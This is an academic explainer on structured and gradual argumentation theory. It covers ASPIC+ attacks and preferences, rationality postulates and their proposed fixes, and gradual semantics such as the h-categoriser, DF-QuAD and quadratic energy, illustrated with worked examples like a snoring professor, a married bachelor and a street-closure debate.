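An undermining or rebutting attack succeeds as a defeat unless its target is strictly stronger than the attacker. An undercutting attack always succeeds. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, explain that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, and that letting a stronger target override it would contradict that preference. An argument against the undercutter's own premises or steps can still defeat it.

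To compare arguments, ASPIC+ starts from a ranking of the rules and another of the ordinary premises. Two principles then turn these rankings into a comparison between arguments:

- The *last-link* principle compares the last defeasible rule in each argument. It looks at the premises only if neither argument uses a defeasible rule.
- The *weakest-link* principle compares everything uncertain in each argument. If both have uncertain premises and defeasible rules, one argument is weaker when its weakest premise and its weakest rule both rank below the other's.

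Prakken's reader shows the difference with a professor who snores in a university library:

- d1: someone who snores ⇒ misbehaves
- d2: someone who misbehaves ⇒ may be denied access
- d3: a professor ⇒ may not be denied access

Suppose that d2 ranks above d3, d3 ranks above d1, and the snoring is less certain than the professorship. The last-link principle compares d2 with d3, so the library may deny access. The weakest-link principle also takes into account d1 and the less certain claim of snoring, so the professor may stay.

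Some researchers prefer the first result, because the two conflicting rules are about access, while d1 only settles what counts as misbehaviour. But rules with the same structure can also be about facts. Someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scottish people presumably like whisky, while fitness lovers presumably do not. Each uncertain step makes the conclusion less credible, so the weakest-link principle seems better in this case. The choice of principle therefore depends on whether the rules are norms or generalisations, and ASPIC+ leaves it to the user.

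The result also depends on which parts of the arguments we compare. Suppose we add a fourth rule, d4, that someone with a sleep disorder does not misbehave by snoring, and rank it above d1 but below d2. If we compare whole arguments by their last links, the argument from the sleep disorder (d4) is weaker than the argument for denying access (d2), so its attack fails. The library may then exclude the professor for misbehaviour, even though the claim of misbehaviour has been defeated. ASPIC+ avoids this by comparing the attacker with the subargument it attacks, here d4 with d1. The attack then succeeds and defeats the argument for exclusion. Modgil and Prakken use an abstract example of this form to argue against methods that apply preferences to arguments without considering their internal structure.

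### The newspaper dispute, formalised

Prakken presents the dispute over the politician's illness informally, but these definitions are enough to formalise it. Both parties accept all the facts, so the facts can be axioms. The principles become four rules:

- s1: the information concerns the politician's health → it is private
- d1: it is private, and the politician objects ⇒ newspapers may not publish it
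- s2: the politician is a minister, and the disease might affect the minister's work → the information has public significance
- d2: it has public significance ⇒ newspapers may publish it

A's first argument, *a*, applies s1 and then d1. B's reply, *b*, applies s2 and then d2. The parties can attack only the two defeasible steps, not the facts or the strict steps. The conclusions of *a* and *b* contradict each other, so each argument rebuts the other.

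| Stage | What changes | Defeats | Status of "may not publish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first argument | The graph contains *a* | None | Accepted under every semantics |
| B's counterargument | *b* enters, and nothing ranks d1 against d2 | *a* and *b* defeat each other | In one of two preferred extensions, and not in the grounded extension |
| A's priority argument | d1 now ranks above d2 | *a* defeats *b* | Accepted under every semantics |

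The last-link and weakest-link principles agree at the third stage because each argument contains only one defeasible rule.

However, A argued for the ranking on the grounds that the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work. Basic ASPIC+ takes the ranking as given and does not represent arguments about it. Modgil and Prakken mention an earlier type of framework in which preferences are conclusions of arguments and can conflict. In such a framework, A's third argument attacks the arrow from *b* to *a*.

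We could also represent A's third argument as an undercutter, which concludes that d2 does not apply when the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work. The result is the same in this dispute, but it would differ if the politician had consented to publication, because *a* could not then be constructed. If privacy merely has priority, *b* would have no rival and newspapers could publish. Undercutting d2 would defeat *b* even without *a*, leaving no argument for publication. The undercutter is therefore stronger than A's claim, which was only that privacy has priority.

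The choice between ordinary premises and axioms matters too. Suppose B brings in a neurologist, who testifies that the disease often impairs judgment. If "the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work" is an ordinary premise, this testimony undermines it. If neither side is stronger, "may not publish" then drops out of the grounded extension again. If the statement is an axiom, B cannot attack it.

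### Audiences with different values

The parties might agree on every fact and still rank the two principles differently, because A cares more about privacy and B more about holding ministers to account. Trevor Bench-Capon designed *value-based frameworks* for such disagreements. Each argument promotes a value, and an *audience* is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's.

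Both audiences start from the same arguments and attacks, but *a* defeats *b* for the audience that puts privacy first, and *b* defeats *a* for the one that puts accountability first. An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does, so *a* and *b* are both only subjectively acceptable. If a third argument defeated *b* for both audiences, for instance by showing that the politician is not a minister, the audiences could agree on the outcome despite their different values.

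This explains how reasonable people can reach different conclusions from the same graph, but it doesn't settle whose ranking should prevail. Value-based frameworks also attach a value to each argument as a whole and, as Modgil and Prakken point out, ignore its structure, so they are open to the mistake in the library example.

### Argument schemes

Somebody, or lately a language model, still has to write the defeasible rules. One source is the study of *argument schemes*, which are common patterns of reasoning that fall short of proof. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued many of them, each with a list of *critical questions* for testing it. Prakken uses Walton's scheme for relying on someone who is in a position to know:

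*A is well placed to know about P; A says that P holds ⇒ P holds.*

Walton's three questions are whether A is in a position to know, whether A did assert P, and whether A is honest and reliable. In ASPIC+, the scheme becomes a defeasible rule, and each question identifies a possible attack. The first two concern the premises, so a negative answer undermines the argument, while the third concerns the link between premises and conclusion, so a negative answer undercuts it. To change the graph, the objector has to supply an argument as well as ask the question. That argument may use another scheme, as when a second witness reports that A is a liar.

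Arguments often chain several schemes together. Suppose a witness, Bob, says he remembers seeing John in Holland Park. Three rules let us infer in turn that Bob does remember this, that he saw John, and that John was there. Prakken then supposes that Bob read newspaper reports of the robbery that included John's picture. Pictures can distort memories, so this undercuts the second inference. The other witness, Jan, is John's friend, which undercuts the first inference from Jan's testimony. As a result, neither witness establishes where John was.

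These undercutters must block one use of a rule without disabling it everywhere, so each name refers to a particular witness and a particular claim. Otherwise, a reason to distrust Jan would discredit every witness in the case.

### What other approaches let one attack

Three other approaches divide the work between premises and rules differently.

| Approach | Arguments consist of | What an objector can attack |
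|---|---|---|
| ASPIC+ | Axioms, ordinary premises, strict and defeasible rules | Ordinary premises, defeasible steps and their conclusions |
| Assumption-based argumentation | Assumptions and strict rules | Assumptions only |
| Defeasible logic programming | Facts, strict and defeasible rules | Conclusions that depend on a defeasible rule |
| Classical deductive argumentation | Premises that logically imply a claim | Premises, and in some versions the claim |

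*Assumption-based argumentation* goes back to *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning* (Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues, 1997). Every assumption has a *contrary*, and the only way to attack the assumption is to prove its contrary. The paper's example is the principle that a person is innocent unless proved guilty. If the principle is written in classical logic as "if a person is not guilty, the person is innocent", the defence has to prove that the accused is not guilty. If "not guilty" is an assumption, the defence can rely on it without proof, and the prosecution has to prove guilt. That proof may rely on assumptions too, which the defence can attack in turn.

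*Defeasible logic programming* keeps both strict and defeasible rules. García and Simari, in *Defeasible Logic Programming*, give the example of Tina, a scared chicken. Birds usually fly, chickens usually don't, and scared chickens usually do. The program concludes that Tina flies without anyone having to rank the rules, because it can compare arguments by *specificity*. *A Framework for Combining Defeasible Argumentation with Labeled Deduction* describes specificity as favouring the argument that has more information or uses fewer defeasible rules. García and Simari see this as an advantage over Reiter's defaults, which list exceptions inside each rule and have to be rewritten when the exceptions change. In defeasible logic programming, the programmer can usually just add another rule.

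The system evaluates an argument by building a tree of its defeaters, their defeaters, and so on. It also treats zombie arguments differently. In García and Simari's version of the Chicago example, whether the man is a pacifist is undecided, but this does not make it undecided whether he has a gun. The system's rules have no names, so an argument cannot undercut one in Pollock's way.

*Classical deductive argumentation* has the simplest arguments. An argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩ in which the premises Φ are consistent and logically imply the claim α, and no proper subset of Φ implies α. Since every step is valid, all the uncertainty is in the premises. "Undercut" has a different meaning in this literature, where it refers to an attack on premises, sometimes several at once. *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (Hunter, 2018) gives an example in which someone recommends a flight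 because it is cheap and luxurious, and an objector replies that no flight is both, without having to say which premise is false. *Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation* (Arieli, Borg and colleagues, 2021) lists nine definitions of attack for approaches of this kind.

Prakken notes that without preferences, the stable and preferred extensions of this approach correspond to the maximal consistent subsets of the premises. Each subset is what remains after removing just enough premises to eliminate the contradictions, and the logic provides no way to choose between them.

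### Does defeasible reasoning need defeasible rules?

Hunter argues that the underlying logic can stay monotonic. In his example, the argument that Sid takes the metro to work has three premises: it is a workday, things are normal, and on a normal workday Sid takes the metro. If Sid is working at home, things are not normal, so learning this adds a counterargument against the second premise. The counterargument defeats the original argument without removing it from the graph. McCarthy's circumscription also states explicitly that nothing abnormal is going on. Hunter adds that ASPIC+ applies its defeasible rules by what is essentially modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P"), so there too new information adds arguments without removing any.

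Modgil and Prakken reply that the deductive approach misdescribes defeasible reasoning. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. These statements are consistent, so a reasoner can accept them all and still wonder whether Nixon was a pacifist. On their view, defeasible reasoning means drawing uncertain conclusions from consistent information, whereas the deductive approach treats it as repairing inconsistent information.

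This objection is strong against someone who writes "if Nixon was a Quaker, he was a pacifist" as a premise, because they have to give that premise up. It is weaker against Hunter's version, in which the reasoner keeps the general statements and gives up only the assumption that Nixon was a normal Quaker or a normal Republican.

The objection from *contraposition* is more serious. In classical logic, "if P then Q" implies "if not Q then not P". Generalisations don't work this way. Most men have no beard, but it does not follow that most people with beards are not men. In a group where 100 of the 500 men and none of the women have beards, 80 per cent of the men have no beard, but everyone with a beard is a man.

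Adding a normality premise does not remove the problem. Prakken shows this with a bird, Tweety, that somebody has observed to be a penguin. The reasoner has three assumptions:

- Tweety is a normal bird as far as flying is concerned.
- Tweety is a normal penguin.
- The observation was normal, so what looked like a penguin was one.

Penguins are abnormal birds with respect to flying. If someone observes that Tweety is a penguin, we want to conclude that Tweety is a penguin and cannot fly. But classical logic also lets us assume that Tweety is a normal bird, infer that it is not a penguin, and conclude that the observation was abnormal. We can restore the right answer by ranking the assumption that the observation is normal above the assumption that Tweety is a normal bird, but critics call this ad hoc because no general principle supports the ranking.

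With defeasible rules, the observation creates a presumption that Tweety is a penguin, and being a penguin undercuts the rule that birds fly. No argument arises against Tweety being a penguin, and the conclusion that it cannot fly holds under any ranking.

This is a good argument against using classical implication for generalisations, but it doesn't show that we need defeasible rules. Assumption-based argumentation also puts all the uncertainty in its premises, but its rules run in only one direction, so it doesn't produce the unwanted argument unless somebody adds the reversed rules. Hunter's own metro example uses a weak logic with the same property. The penguin case depends on whether the conditional can be applied in reverse, which is a separate question from whether the uncertainty belongs to a premise or a rule.

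A translation makes this clearer. Dung and Phan Minh Thang replace each defeasible rule with a strict rule that has two extra assumptions, one saying that the rule applies and the other that its conclusion's negation has not been established. The privacy principle then becomes:

*It is private; the politician objects; d1 applies; nothing establishes that newspapers may publish it → newspapers may not publish it.*

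An undercutter attacks the third condition and a rebuttal attacks the fourth. Dung and Thang proved, for a version of ASPIC+ without preferences or a separate knowledge base, that the translation gives the same conclusions under grounded, preferred and stable semantics. Prakken considers it an open question whether ASPIC+ as a whole has such a translation.

For that simpler version, the choice is mostly about convenience. Having only one kind of attack keeps the theory simple and lets one set of tools serve several systems. Modgil and Prakken prefer to keep the three kinds separate because people argue by objecting to a premise, offering a contrary reason or pointing out an exception, and users can more easily follow formal arguments that use the same kinds of attack.

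## Keeping the accepted conclusions consistent

Rules that each look sensible can produce an absurd set of conclusions when a system like ASPIC+ combines them. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found this fault in several published systems, including the first version of ASPIC. Caminada's later handbook chapter, *Rationality Postulates*, retells their example about a man named John.

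John wears a ring, and people who wear a ring are usually married. He is also a regular nightclubber, and regular nightclubbers are usually bachelors. By definition, married people have a spouse and bachelors do not. The generalisations about rings and nightclubs are defeasible rules, the two definitions are strict rules, and no rule outranks another. They give six arguments:

- A1: John wears a ring.
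- A2: John is a regular nightclubber.
- A3: A1 ⇒ John is married.
- A4: A2 ⇒ John is a bachelor.
- A5: A3 → John has a spouse.
- A6: A4 → John does not have a spouse.

A3 and A4 do not attack each other, because the program does not treat "married" and "bachelor" as contradictory. Only A5 and A6 contradict each other, and both end with a strict step. ASPIC+ uses *restricted rebut*, which bans attacks on the conclusion of a strict step, so neither attacks the other. ASPIC− uses *unrestricted rebut*, which allows such attacks if the attacked argument contains at least one defeasible step.

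Under unrestricted rebut, A5 and A6 defeat each other and nothing attacks the other four arguments, so the grounded extension is {A1, A2, A3, A4}. Its conclusions include that John is married and that he is a bachelor, but neither that he has a spouse nor that he does not.

Under restricted rebut, the graph has no attacks, so every semantics accepts all six arguments, including the one that concludes John has a spouse and the one that concludes he does not.

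### Three postulates

Caminada and Amgoud proposed three requirements, which they called *rationality postulates*, for any system with strict and defeasible rules:

- *Direct consistency*: the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- *Closure under strict rules*: if the accepted conclusions include all the conditions of a strict rule, they also include its conclusion.
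- *Indirect consistency*: applying the strict rules to the accepted conclusions, as many times as possible, never produces a contradiction.

Each extension has to meet these requirements, and so does the set of conclusions that all the extensions share.

| Postulate | John under unrestricted rebut | John under restricted rebut |
|---|---|---|
| Direct consistency | Holds | Fails, because he has a spouse and does not |
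| Closure | Fails, because he is married but "has a spouse" is missing | Holds |
| Indirect consistency | Fails | Fails |

A system that satisfies direct consistency and closure also satisfies indirect consistency. A violation of indirect consistency alone is easy to miss because the output contains no explicit contradiction. The contradiction appears only when a user reads that John is married and a bachelor and applies the definitions of both words.

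Some earlier systems used a wider definition of conflict to avoid such results. In Prakken and Sartor's system, two arguments conflict if strict rules can extend them to contradictory conclusions. This handles the John example, but not cases where a strict rule needs one conclusion from each argument to contradict a known fact. García and Simari's system detects the conflict in those cases because it checks what the two conclusions imply together, but it misses contradictions that also depend on the arguments' intermediate conclusions.

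### Running the strict rules backwards

Caminada and Amgoud solved this problem by adding rules that the strict rules already imply. For example, if everyone who is married has a spouse, then someone without a spouse is not married. This inference, called contraposition, gives the wrong results for generalisations such as "most men have no beard", but it is safe for strict rules because they have no exceptions.

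The two new rules are "no spouse → not married" and "has a spouse → not a bachelor". They allow two more arguments:

- A7: A5 → John is not a bachelor.
- A8: A6 → John is not married.

Under restricted rebut, A7 defeats A4, whose conclusion comes from a defeasible step, and also A6 and A8, which contain A4. In the same way, A8 defeats A3, A5 and A7. The extensions are now:

| Semantics | Extension | What it accepts about John |
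|---|---|---|
| Grounded | {A1, A2} | He wears a ring and goes to nightclubs |
| Preferred | {A1, A2, A3, A5, A7} | He is also married, has a spouse and is not a bachelor |
| Preferred | {A1, A2, A4, A6, A8} | He is also a bachelor, has no spouse and is not married |

All three satisfy the postulates.

Rules with several conditions need a more general operation, *transposition*, which swaps one condition with the conclusion and negates both. Suppose John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a two-seat tandem. The rule "Mary and Suzy are on it → John is not" has two transposed versions, "John and Suzy are on it → Mary is not" and "John and Mary are on it → Suzy is not". A rule with *k* conditions has at most *k* transpositions, so adding them all doesn't enlarge the rule set much.

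Caminada's proof that this works assumes, for contradiction, that an extension contains an argument A for some conclusion and an argument B for its negation. If the strict rules are consistent, at least one of the two must contain a defeasible step; say it is A. Every step after A's last defeasible step is strict, so we can start from B's conclusion and run those strict steps backwards to reach the negation of the defeasible step's conclusion. This gives a new argument, D, which attacks A. The extension has to defend A, so it must contain some argument C that defeats D. But all the defeasible steps in D come from A or B, so C defeats A or B as well. The extension therefore contains a conflict, which contradicts its definition.

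### What the ranking of arguments must satisfy

If the nightclub rule ranks above the ring rule, A7 is too weak to defeat A4, while A8 still defeats A3. The only extension is then {A1, A2, A4, A6, A8}, in which John is a bachelor.

Other rankings can make the accepted conclusions inconsistent again. In the tandem example, the arguments that Mary and Suzy will ride combine into an argument that John will not, and each of the other two pairs yields an argument against the third person riding. If all three combined arguments ranked below the arguments they attack, every attack would fail and the system would accept that all three people ride a tandem with two seats. In a tutorial on ASPIC+, Modgil illustrates the same problem with three premises that cannot all be true.

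Modgil and Prakken therefore require a *reasonable* ordering. Arguments with no uncertain part must rank above all others, strict steps must not change an argument's strength, and the comparisons must not be circular. The last-link and weakest-link principles both meet these conditions. In the tandem example, the argument from the lowest-ranked of the three defeasible rules cannot outrank the argument built from the other two. ASPIC+ satisfies all three postulates under grounded, preferred and stable semantics if the axioms are consistent, the strict rules are closed under transposition and the ordering is reasonable.

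### The price of unrestricted rebut

Transposition alone does not guarantee consistent conclusions under unrestricted rebut. The argument that John will ride can now attack the argument that he will not, because that argument depends on defeasible steps about Mary and Suzy. The arguments that Mary and Suzy will ride can attack their counterarguments in the same way. The three arguments for riding therefore defend themselves against every attack, and together with the facts they form an extension that is both preferred and stable. This extension is not closed under the strict rules, and applying them produces a contradiction.

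The grounded extension avoids this, because none of the riders' defences leads back to an unattacked argument. Caminada and colleagues proved that grounded semantics with transposed rules satisfies the three postulates under unrestricted rebut if the defeasible rules have either no ranking or a total ranking, which compares every pair of rules.

Caminada calls the choice between restricted and unrestricted rebut a dilemma. Restricted rebut works with all the main semantics, but it stops Mary from objecting directly to Bob's two conference trips. Unrestricted rebut allows her objection, but requires the system to be as cautious as grounded semantics.

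### An argument about coffee that cancels the weather forecast

Making every valid inference of classical logic a strict rule provides all the transposed rules at once. But this creates a new problem, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything.

In Caminada's example, John says that a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says that it doesn't, and a weather forecaster predicts rain. In classical logic, John's and Mary's contradictory conclusions can be combined into an argument that it will not rain, which attacks the forecast. Grounded semantics accepts neither John's argument nor Mary's, so it cannot reject their combined argument and therefore does not accept the forecast.

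Preferred semantics handles this case because each preferred extension accepts either John's claim or Mary's and so defeats the combined argument. But if John adds that he is unreliable, and Mary says the same of herself, each admission undercuts the speaker's claim about the coffee and also itself, since both rest on the word of an unreliable person. No admissible set can contain these admissions or defeat them, so the claims about the coffee stay undecided, and so does the combined argument. As a result, preferred semantics also fails to accept the forecast.

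Two further postulates rule this out:

- *Non-interference*: if two bodies of information share no vocabulary, merging them does not change what either one implies about its own subject.
- *Crash resistance*: no body of information can make the contents of every unrelated body of information irrelevant.

The plain coffee example violates non-interference under grounded semantics. With the two admissions added, stable semantics violates crash resistance as well, because the graph has no stable extension no matter what else is added to it. The three witnesses who called each other liars caused the same kind of failure. Caminada's practical worry is that two people could whisper these remarks to a robot that reasons this way, and it would stop drawing conclusions.

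Banning strict rules with contradictory conditions does not help, because two steps that each start from consistent conditions can have the same effect. From "there is sugar" it follows that there is sugar or it will not rain. Combined with "there is no sugar", this implies that it will not rain.

### Proposed cures and their costs

Yining Wu and Mikołaj Podlaszewski delete every argument whose steps contradict each other before evaluating the graph. This removes the argument against rain and satisfies all five postulates, but only if no rule outranks another. They found a counterexample to closure when preferences follow the last-link principle.

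Diana Grooters and Prakken instead let a strict rule apply only to a consistent set of statements, and never directly after another strict rule, which blocks the two-step route. Prakken reports that their system, which allows preferences, prevents a contradiction from implying everything. Because of these restrictions, however, it satisfies only weaker versions of closure and indirect consistency, which do not cover chains of strict rules.

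Jesse Heyninck and Christian Straßer let an argument attack several conclusions at once by concluding that at least one of them is false. Their approach satisfies closure, consistency and non-interference without needing restricted rebut, but only under grounded semantics and when there are no undercutting attacks.

Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, combine this kind of attack with a second type of arrow, which runs from the arguments that a strict rule uses to the argument it produces. If the produced argument is rejected, this arrow allows one of the arguments it came from to be rejected too. They prove all five postulates for a version of preferred semantics that handles preferences and undercutting. Their approach requires a total ranking of the arguments and a more complicated graph than Dung's. They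 also point out an error in an earlier proof for a similar system, where the proof overlooked strict rules with no conditions.

All these systems can require a lot of computation. ASPIC+'s guarantee of consistency assumes that the reasoner has built every argument the rules allow. If the strict rules are those of classical logic, there are infinitely many such arguments. For first-order logic, which includes statements about "all" and "some", no procedure can always decide whether a conclusion follows.

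D'Agostino and Modgil, in *A Fully Rational Account of Structured Argumentation Under Resource Bounds*, drop this assumption in a version called Dialectical ASPIC+. Each argument separates the claims the arguer commits to from those supposed only for the sake of argument. Mary can then commit to the budget, suppose that Bob attends one conference, and conclude that he cannot attend the other.

An arguer can also suppose everything that an opponent has claimed and derive a contradiction. Nobody can attack this argument, because the arguer commits to nothing, and it succeeds whatever the ranking. In the coffee example, the arguer supposes John's and Mary's claims and derives a contradiction, which defeats the argument against rain. The forecast is therefore accepted, even under grounded semantics.

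For this, the reasoner only needs to be able to build the parts of any argument it has built, relabel commitments as suppositions and vice versa, and merge two arguments with contradictory conclusions into a challenge of this kind. D'Agostino and Modgil prove that no admissible set then contains committed arguments for contradictory conclusions, even if the ranking is not reasonable.

The consistency guarantee covers only the arguments the reasoner has built, so its beliefs can still contain a contradiction it has not yet derived. Whether a defeat counts also depends on what the other side has committed to, which makes the graph harder to evaluate. For non-interference, either the logic must not use irrelevant premises, or adding an irrelevant premise must never make an argument stronger.

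### Consistent conclusions can be false

Not everyone accepts that rational beliefs must satisfy the postulates. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, it seems rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Closure then requires believing that all of them will lose, although one is certain to win. Prakken formalises the view that we should accept each belief but not their conjunction, because the risk of error accumulates when a conclusion depends on many uncertain beliefs. He keeps direct consistency but requires closure and indirect consistency only where at most one uncertain argument is involved.

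This weaker standard still rules out the married bachelor, because each definition applies to a single uncertain conclusion and the results contradict each other directly. But it does not by itself rule out three people riding the tandem, because deriving that contradiction requires applying a rule to two uncertain conclusions together. The weaker standard therefore suits beliefs about a lottery better than plans that someone must act on.

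The full postulates only constrain how the conclusions relate to one another. Both of John's preferred extensions satisfy them, though at most one can be right about his marriage. If he inherited the ring from his grandfather and has never married, the extension with a spouse is wrong but still satisfies the postulates. Modgil's tutorial describes the semantics in similarly modest terms. A belief gets its status by surviving the challenges made so far, and it is not compared with an independent standard of truth.

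A mistaken strict rule is especially harmful because closure spreads its error to new conclusions and transposition spreads it to the rule's conditions. Caminada mentions researchers who think every strict rule has exceptions if one looks hard enough. For instance, the rule that someone with money for only two products cannot get a third fails if that person is willing to steal. He replies that a model may leave out such exceptions when they are irrelevant to its purpose. However, a model can satisfy the postulates even if the modeller has left out exceptions that are relevant.

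## Giving arguments degrees of strength

The semantics so far sort arguments into at most three groups (in, out and undecided), but some decisions need finer distinctions. In *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) describe someone deciding whether to have a picnic. Bad weather and absent friends together would make it a bad idea, but both lie in the future, so the planner can only assume them. Nothing attacks either assumption, so every semantics described so far accepts both and rejects the picnic. The result is the same whether the assumptions come from a reliable forecast and the friends' online profiles or from a vague hunch.

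A *gradual semantics* instead gives each argument a degree of strength, usually between 0 and 1. A *ranking-based semantics* only orders the arguments from strongest to weakest. Every gradual semantics yields a ranking, but a ranking alone doesn't show whether the strongest argument is strong or weak.

### Scores from attacks alone

One of the simplest gradual semantics is the *h-categoriser*, which Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter introduced in 2001:

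strength of *a* = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of *a*'s attackers)

In the wet streets example, nothing attacks C, so its strength is 1. B has one attacker of strength 1, so it gets 1/2, and A gets 1/1.5, or about 0.67. C's attack on B therefore restores only part of A's strength.

The burglary graph contains a cycle, so we have to solve for the scores together. The two alibis attack each other and get the same strength *x*, where *x* = 1/(1 + *x*), so *x* is about 0.62. The other scores follow from this value. The last column adds *e*, the argument that the two witnesses contradict each other and neither is reliable.

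| Argument | Without *e* | With *e* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*: the two alibis | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| *c*: no alibi, so her denial is worth nothing | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| *d*: her denial | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| *e*: neither witness is reliable | | 1 |

Without *e*, the denial ranks first, which fits its sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics. With *e*, all the earlier semantics reject the denial, but the h-categoriser still ranks it above its attacker *c*, because an argument with a single attacker can never score below 0.5. A score of 0.65 therefore does not establish that an argument is accepted, and using 0.5 as the threshold for belief will sometimes give a different result from Dung's semantics on the same graph.

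We can put weights on arguments or on attacks. An argument's weight replaces the 1 in the numerator, and an attack's weight multiplies the attacker's strength in the sum. If lacking an alibi is only a weak reason to disregard a denial, we might give *c*'s attack on *d* a weight of 0.5. In the graph without *e*, this raises *d*'s strength from 0.69 to 0.82.

### What support could mean

People also give reasons in favour of each other's arguments. A *bipolar* framework represents this support with a second kind of arrow. Attack is easy to interpret, since nobody should accept both an argument and a successful objection to it, but Prakken points out that the meaning of support is much less clear.

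Suppose that phone records place the suspect's phone in Leeds, which supports the waiter's story that she was there. An objector replies that her sister had the phone that day. There are at least three ways to read the support:

- *Deductive support* means that anyone who accepts the phone argument must accept the waiter's. Whatever attacks the waiter's argument then attacks the phone argument too, so the ticket inspector's evidence counts against both.
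- *Necessary support* means that the waiter's argument cannot stand without the phone argument. The objection about the sister then also defeats the waiter's argument, which is absurd here because the waiter remembers her anyway.
- Support as a *reason* means only that the phone argument makes the waiter's story more credible. The objection then takes away that extra credibility and does no other damage.

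The first two readings turn each support into additional attacks, after which Dung's semantics apply as usual. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that support then adds convenience but no expressive power.

Andrea Cohen and colleagues compared three such translations with ASPIC+, where support depends on the structure of the arguments. One argument may support another by being part of it, sharing its conclusion, or establishing one of its premises or intermediate conclusions. Prakken reports that they found only one full match, between necessary support and the part-whole relation. That match makes sense because an argument cannot stand without its parts. For the other relations, none of the three translations reproduced ASPIC+'s results.

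### Base scores, attacks and supports together

Most gradual semantics that include support treat it as a reason in favour of the supported argument. They apply to a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* (QBAF), which has a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a *base score* between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before we count its attackers and supporters.

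An *aggregation* function first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number. An *influence* function then uses that number to raise or lower the argument's base score. Two widely used semantics differ in both functions.

*DF-QuAD*, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", dates from 2016. It multiplies:

π = product of (1 − strength) over the attackers − product of (1 − strength) over the supporters

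An empty product counts as 1. The final strength is τ(1 + π) if π ≤ 0 and τ + (1 − τ)π if π > 0, where τ is the base score.

*Quadratic energy*, which Nico Potyka introduced in 2018, adds:

α = sum of the supporters' strengths − sum of the attackers' strengths

It then computes E = α²/(1 + α²). The final strength is τ(1 − E) if α is negative or zero, and τ + (1 − τ)E if α is positive.

Suppose a council is considering the claim that it should close a street to cars, and the claim has a base score of 0.5. An argument of strength 0.6, that the shops would lose customers, attacks the claim, and an argument of strength 0.3, that the air would be cleaner, supports it. Later somebody attacks the argument about the shops with an argument of strength 0.5, that shops on a similar street gained customers.

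| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on the claim | 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 |
| Claim | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.09/1.09) ≈ 0.46 |
| Argument about the shops, after the reply | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.25/1.25) = 0.48 |
| Claim, after the reply | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.0324/1.0324) ≈ 0.48 |

Under DF-QuAD, the reply halves the objection's strength to 0.3, which exactly cancels the supporter, so the claim returns to its base score. Under quadratic energy, the objection stays slightly stronger than the supporter, but the claim falls barely below its base score because the model squares the small difference between them.

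The choice of semantics can change a claim's final strength substantially. In an example about AI and jobs, Alfano and colleagues start with a claim at 0.5, an attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.19, quadratic energy gives 0.37, and a semantics based on the exponential function gives 0.41. The paper also reports 0.62 for a fourth semantics, modelled on neural networks, and concludes that semantics can give opposite results. But the formula it states for this semantics gives 0.35, so all four put the claim below 0.5 in this example, though by different amounts.

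All these results depend on the base scores, which the formulas don't supply. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, used DF-QuAD to check whether summaries of European Parliament debates preserve the balance of argument. They gave each proposal a base score of 0.5 and each argument from a speech 0.2, because 0.2 "gave reasonable results" in early trials, and they report that other values had little effect on their interpretations. That is unsurprising for a check on which side of 0.5 a proposal falls. If all the speech arguments have the same base score, and none of them is itself attacked or supported, the side depends only on whether more of them support the proposal or attack it. Their base score does affect the proposal's final strength. Three unopposed supporters raise a proposal to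 0.74 if their base scores are 0.2, and to 0.94 if they are 0.5.

*Have You Been Convinced* (2026) applies gradual semantics to online discussions. It notes that earlier work mostly used small, hand-built graphs and left open how to set arguments' initial strengths in large real debates.

### Principles that pull apart

Researchers compare semantics by asking which principles each one satisfies. Amgoud and Ben-Naim, in *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, proposed a set for graphs with base scores, attacks and supports, and Alfano and colleagues check six semantics against twelve principles. Some are uncontroversial. For example, an argument with no attackers or supporters should keep its base score, and an argument of strength 0 should affect nothing. Others are harder to satisfy:

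- *Monotonicity*: if one argument has at least as high a base score as another, all of its supporters and none but its attackers, it should end up at least as strong.
- *Weakening*: an argument with stronger attackers than supporters should end up below its base score.
- *Open-mindedness*: enough evidence should be able to bring any argument arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

DF-QuAD can violate weakening when arguments have strength 1. A supporter of strength 1 makes the second product zero, so the balance can never be negative, and no number of attackers can push the claim below its base score. For example, a claim with two attackers and one supporter, all of strength 1, keeps its base score. Without the supporter, a single attacker of strength 1 would reduce the claim's strength to 0, whatever its base score.

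Alfano and colleagues also mark DF-QuAD as failing monotonicity, while *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) says it satisfies monotonicity and fails only the strict version. The formulas support the second view. Removing an attacker or adding a supporter can never lower π, and raising π can never lower the score. The strict version fails because it requires a change, and once one attacker has strength 1, adding another changes nothing.

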